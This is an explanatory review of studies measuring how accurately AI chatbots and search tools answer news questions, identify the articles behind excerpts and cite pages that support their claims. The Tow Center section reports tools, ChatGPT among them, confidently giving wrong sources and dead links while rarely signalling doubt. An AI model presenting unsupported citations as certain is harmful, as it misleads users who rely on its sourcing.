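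Results also vary by type of product. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU and BBC had left out Google's version of these summaries because it often didn't appear for news questions.

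### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. The test resembles KILT's retrieval task, with the live web in place of the snapshot. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

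The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they more often gave a definite answer instead of declining. Grok 3 gave a citation that led to an error page for 154 of its 200 queries.

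These rates don't apply to everyday questions, since few people use an assistant to find the source of an excerpt. The researchers ran each query only once, and some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool can't be expected to identify an article it can't open, but it could tell the user that it can't.

OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center without addressing the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

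### Whether cited pages support the text

By 2026, broken links were rare in research reports from leading models, but unsupported claims were not. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models the same search tools and had each write reports with citations. A program opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim:

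| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining too many sources.

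The scoring may explain part of the drop. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant to attribute to that page, so longer passages would produce more failures. The sample may also be smaller than reported. The paper lists 130 queries, but its success rates, such as 96.7% and 83.3%, are consistent with 30. Onweller and colleagues, who work for the consultancy PwC, tested the models in their own research agent, so the model companies' products may cite better or worse.

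Estimates of citation quality depend heavily on what counts as support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered open biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support would raise the success rate from 37% to 84%. The results also varied by judge. When a second model judged the citations, the share pointing to the wrong paper was 10.6%.

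Rao and colleagues cite a test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another test they cite, based on tasks from real Perplexity use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A buyer can't use these numbers to choose between products without knowing how each test scores citations that only partly support a claim.

### Search on and off

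In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps when the answer is too new to be in a model's weights. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and asked six chatbots to answer them. With search, accuracy ranged from 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 85.0%.

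They then turned search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but the models could often infer the answer from what they already knew about an ongoing story. GPT-5's accuracy fell the least, by 31 percentage points, and Grok 4's fell the most, by 46.

The high scores depend partly on the format. On a separate day in April, accuracy was 86.9% when the chatbots chose from answer options and about 71% when they wrote their own answers. The BBC is also easy to find on the web, and Suzgun and colleagues expect lower scores for less prominent outlets. They tested the chatbots through the developers' programming interfaces with built-in search switched on, and these may not behave exactly like the apps.

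Developers' figures are harder to interpret. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reports that 1.1% of claims from GPT-5 Thinking and 0.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect, in a test that used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic with browsing, what appears to be the same GPT-5 model had an error rate four times as high, presumably because the prompts or the grading differed. Neither test compares results with and without search. The matched comparisons come from outside researchers, such as Suzgun and colleagues on news and Fan and colleagues on difficult professional questions.

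OpenAI's rates look far better than the broadcasters', but they count claims, and the broadcasters count answers. If each claim has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At GPT-4o's error rate in OpenAI's browsing test, $p = 0.129$ per claim, an answer with seven claims would have a 62% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. The journalists found some inaccuracy in 51% of ChatGPT's answers, which then came from GPT-4o, and a significant inaccuracy in 20%. The two results don't obviously conflict, though the number of claims is a guess, errors tend to cluster, and the questions were different. Even at 0.8% per claim, about one answer in 18 would contain an error.

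### Questions that contain a mistake

Users also misremember things. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 news questions, for example by crediting a think tank's figure to a different organisation. Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions over the same days, but only between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills, and an editor needs both to correct text. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. The altered questions were all in English and were designed to mislead, so users' accidental errors may reduce accuracy less.

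### Tracing an error to its cause

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing adequate, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related page with different details. They conclude that retrieval causes over 70% of errors. But Hu and colleagues found that most failures of the strongest models involved distraction or misreading after the search.

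The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they can label the same error differently. When a chatbot finds a page on the right topic but takes the wrong figure from it, one study can call this a retrieval error and the other a distraction. Hu and colleagues' method separates the two better because it changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes. Suzgun and colleagues' three judges had to infer the cause, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

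Some answers marked wrong may be true. A BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language industry sources gave 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered 10% was marked wrong because the test measured whether answers matched the BBC's report. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge. Chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages, so such answers probably contribute to the low accuracy on those questions, 79.3% against about 90% for the other languages.

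*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a model visited from the ones it cited, and warns against treating an assistant's citations as a complete record of what it read. Contracts and blocking also affect which sources an assistant cites. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. The difference may reflect how each company treats the BBC's restrictions on crawlers more than how well its product searches.

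Someone with access to a system's internal steps can trace an error to the component that introduced it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method for doing this in research agents where one component passes notes to the next. An annotator compares each sentence with the text that the component received. If that text doesn't support the sentence, the component introduced the error. If the text supports it but the citation is missing, the annotator checks whether the component dropped the citation or never received one. Applying this method to ChatGPT or Gemini would require logs that their developers hold.
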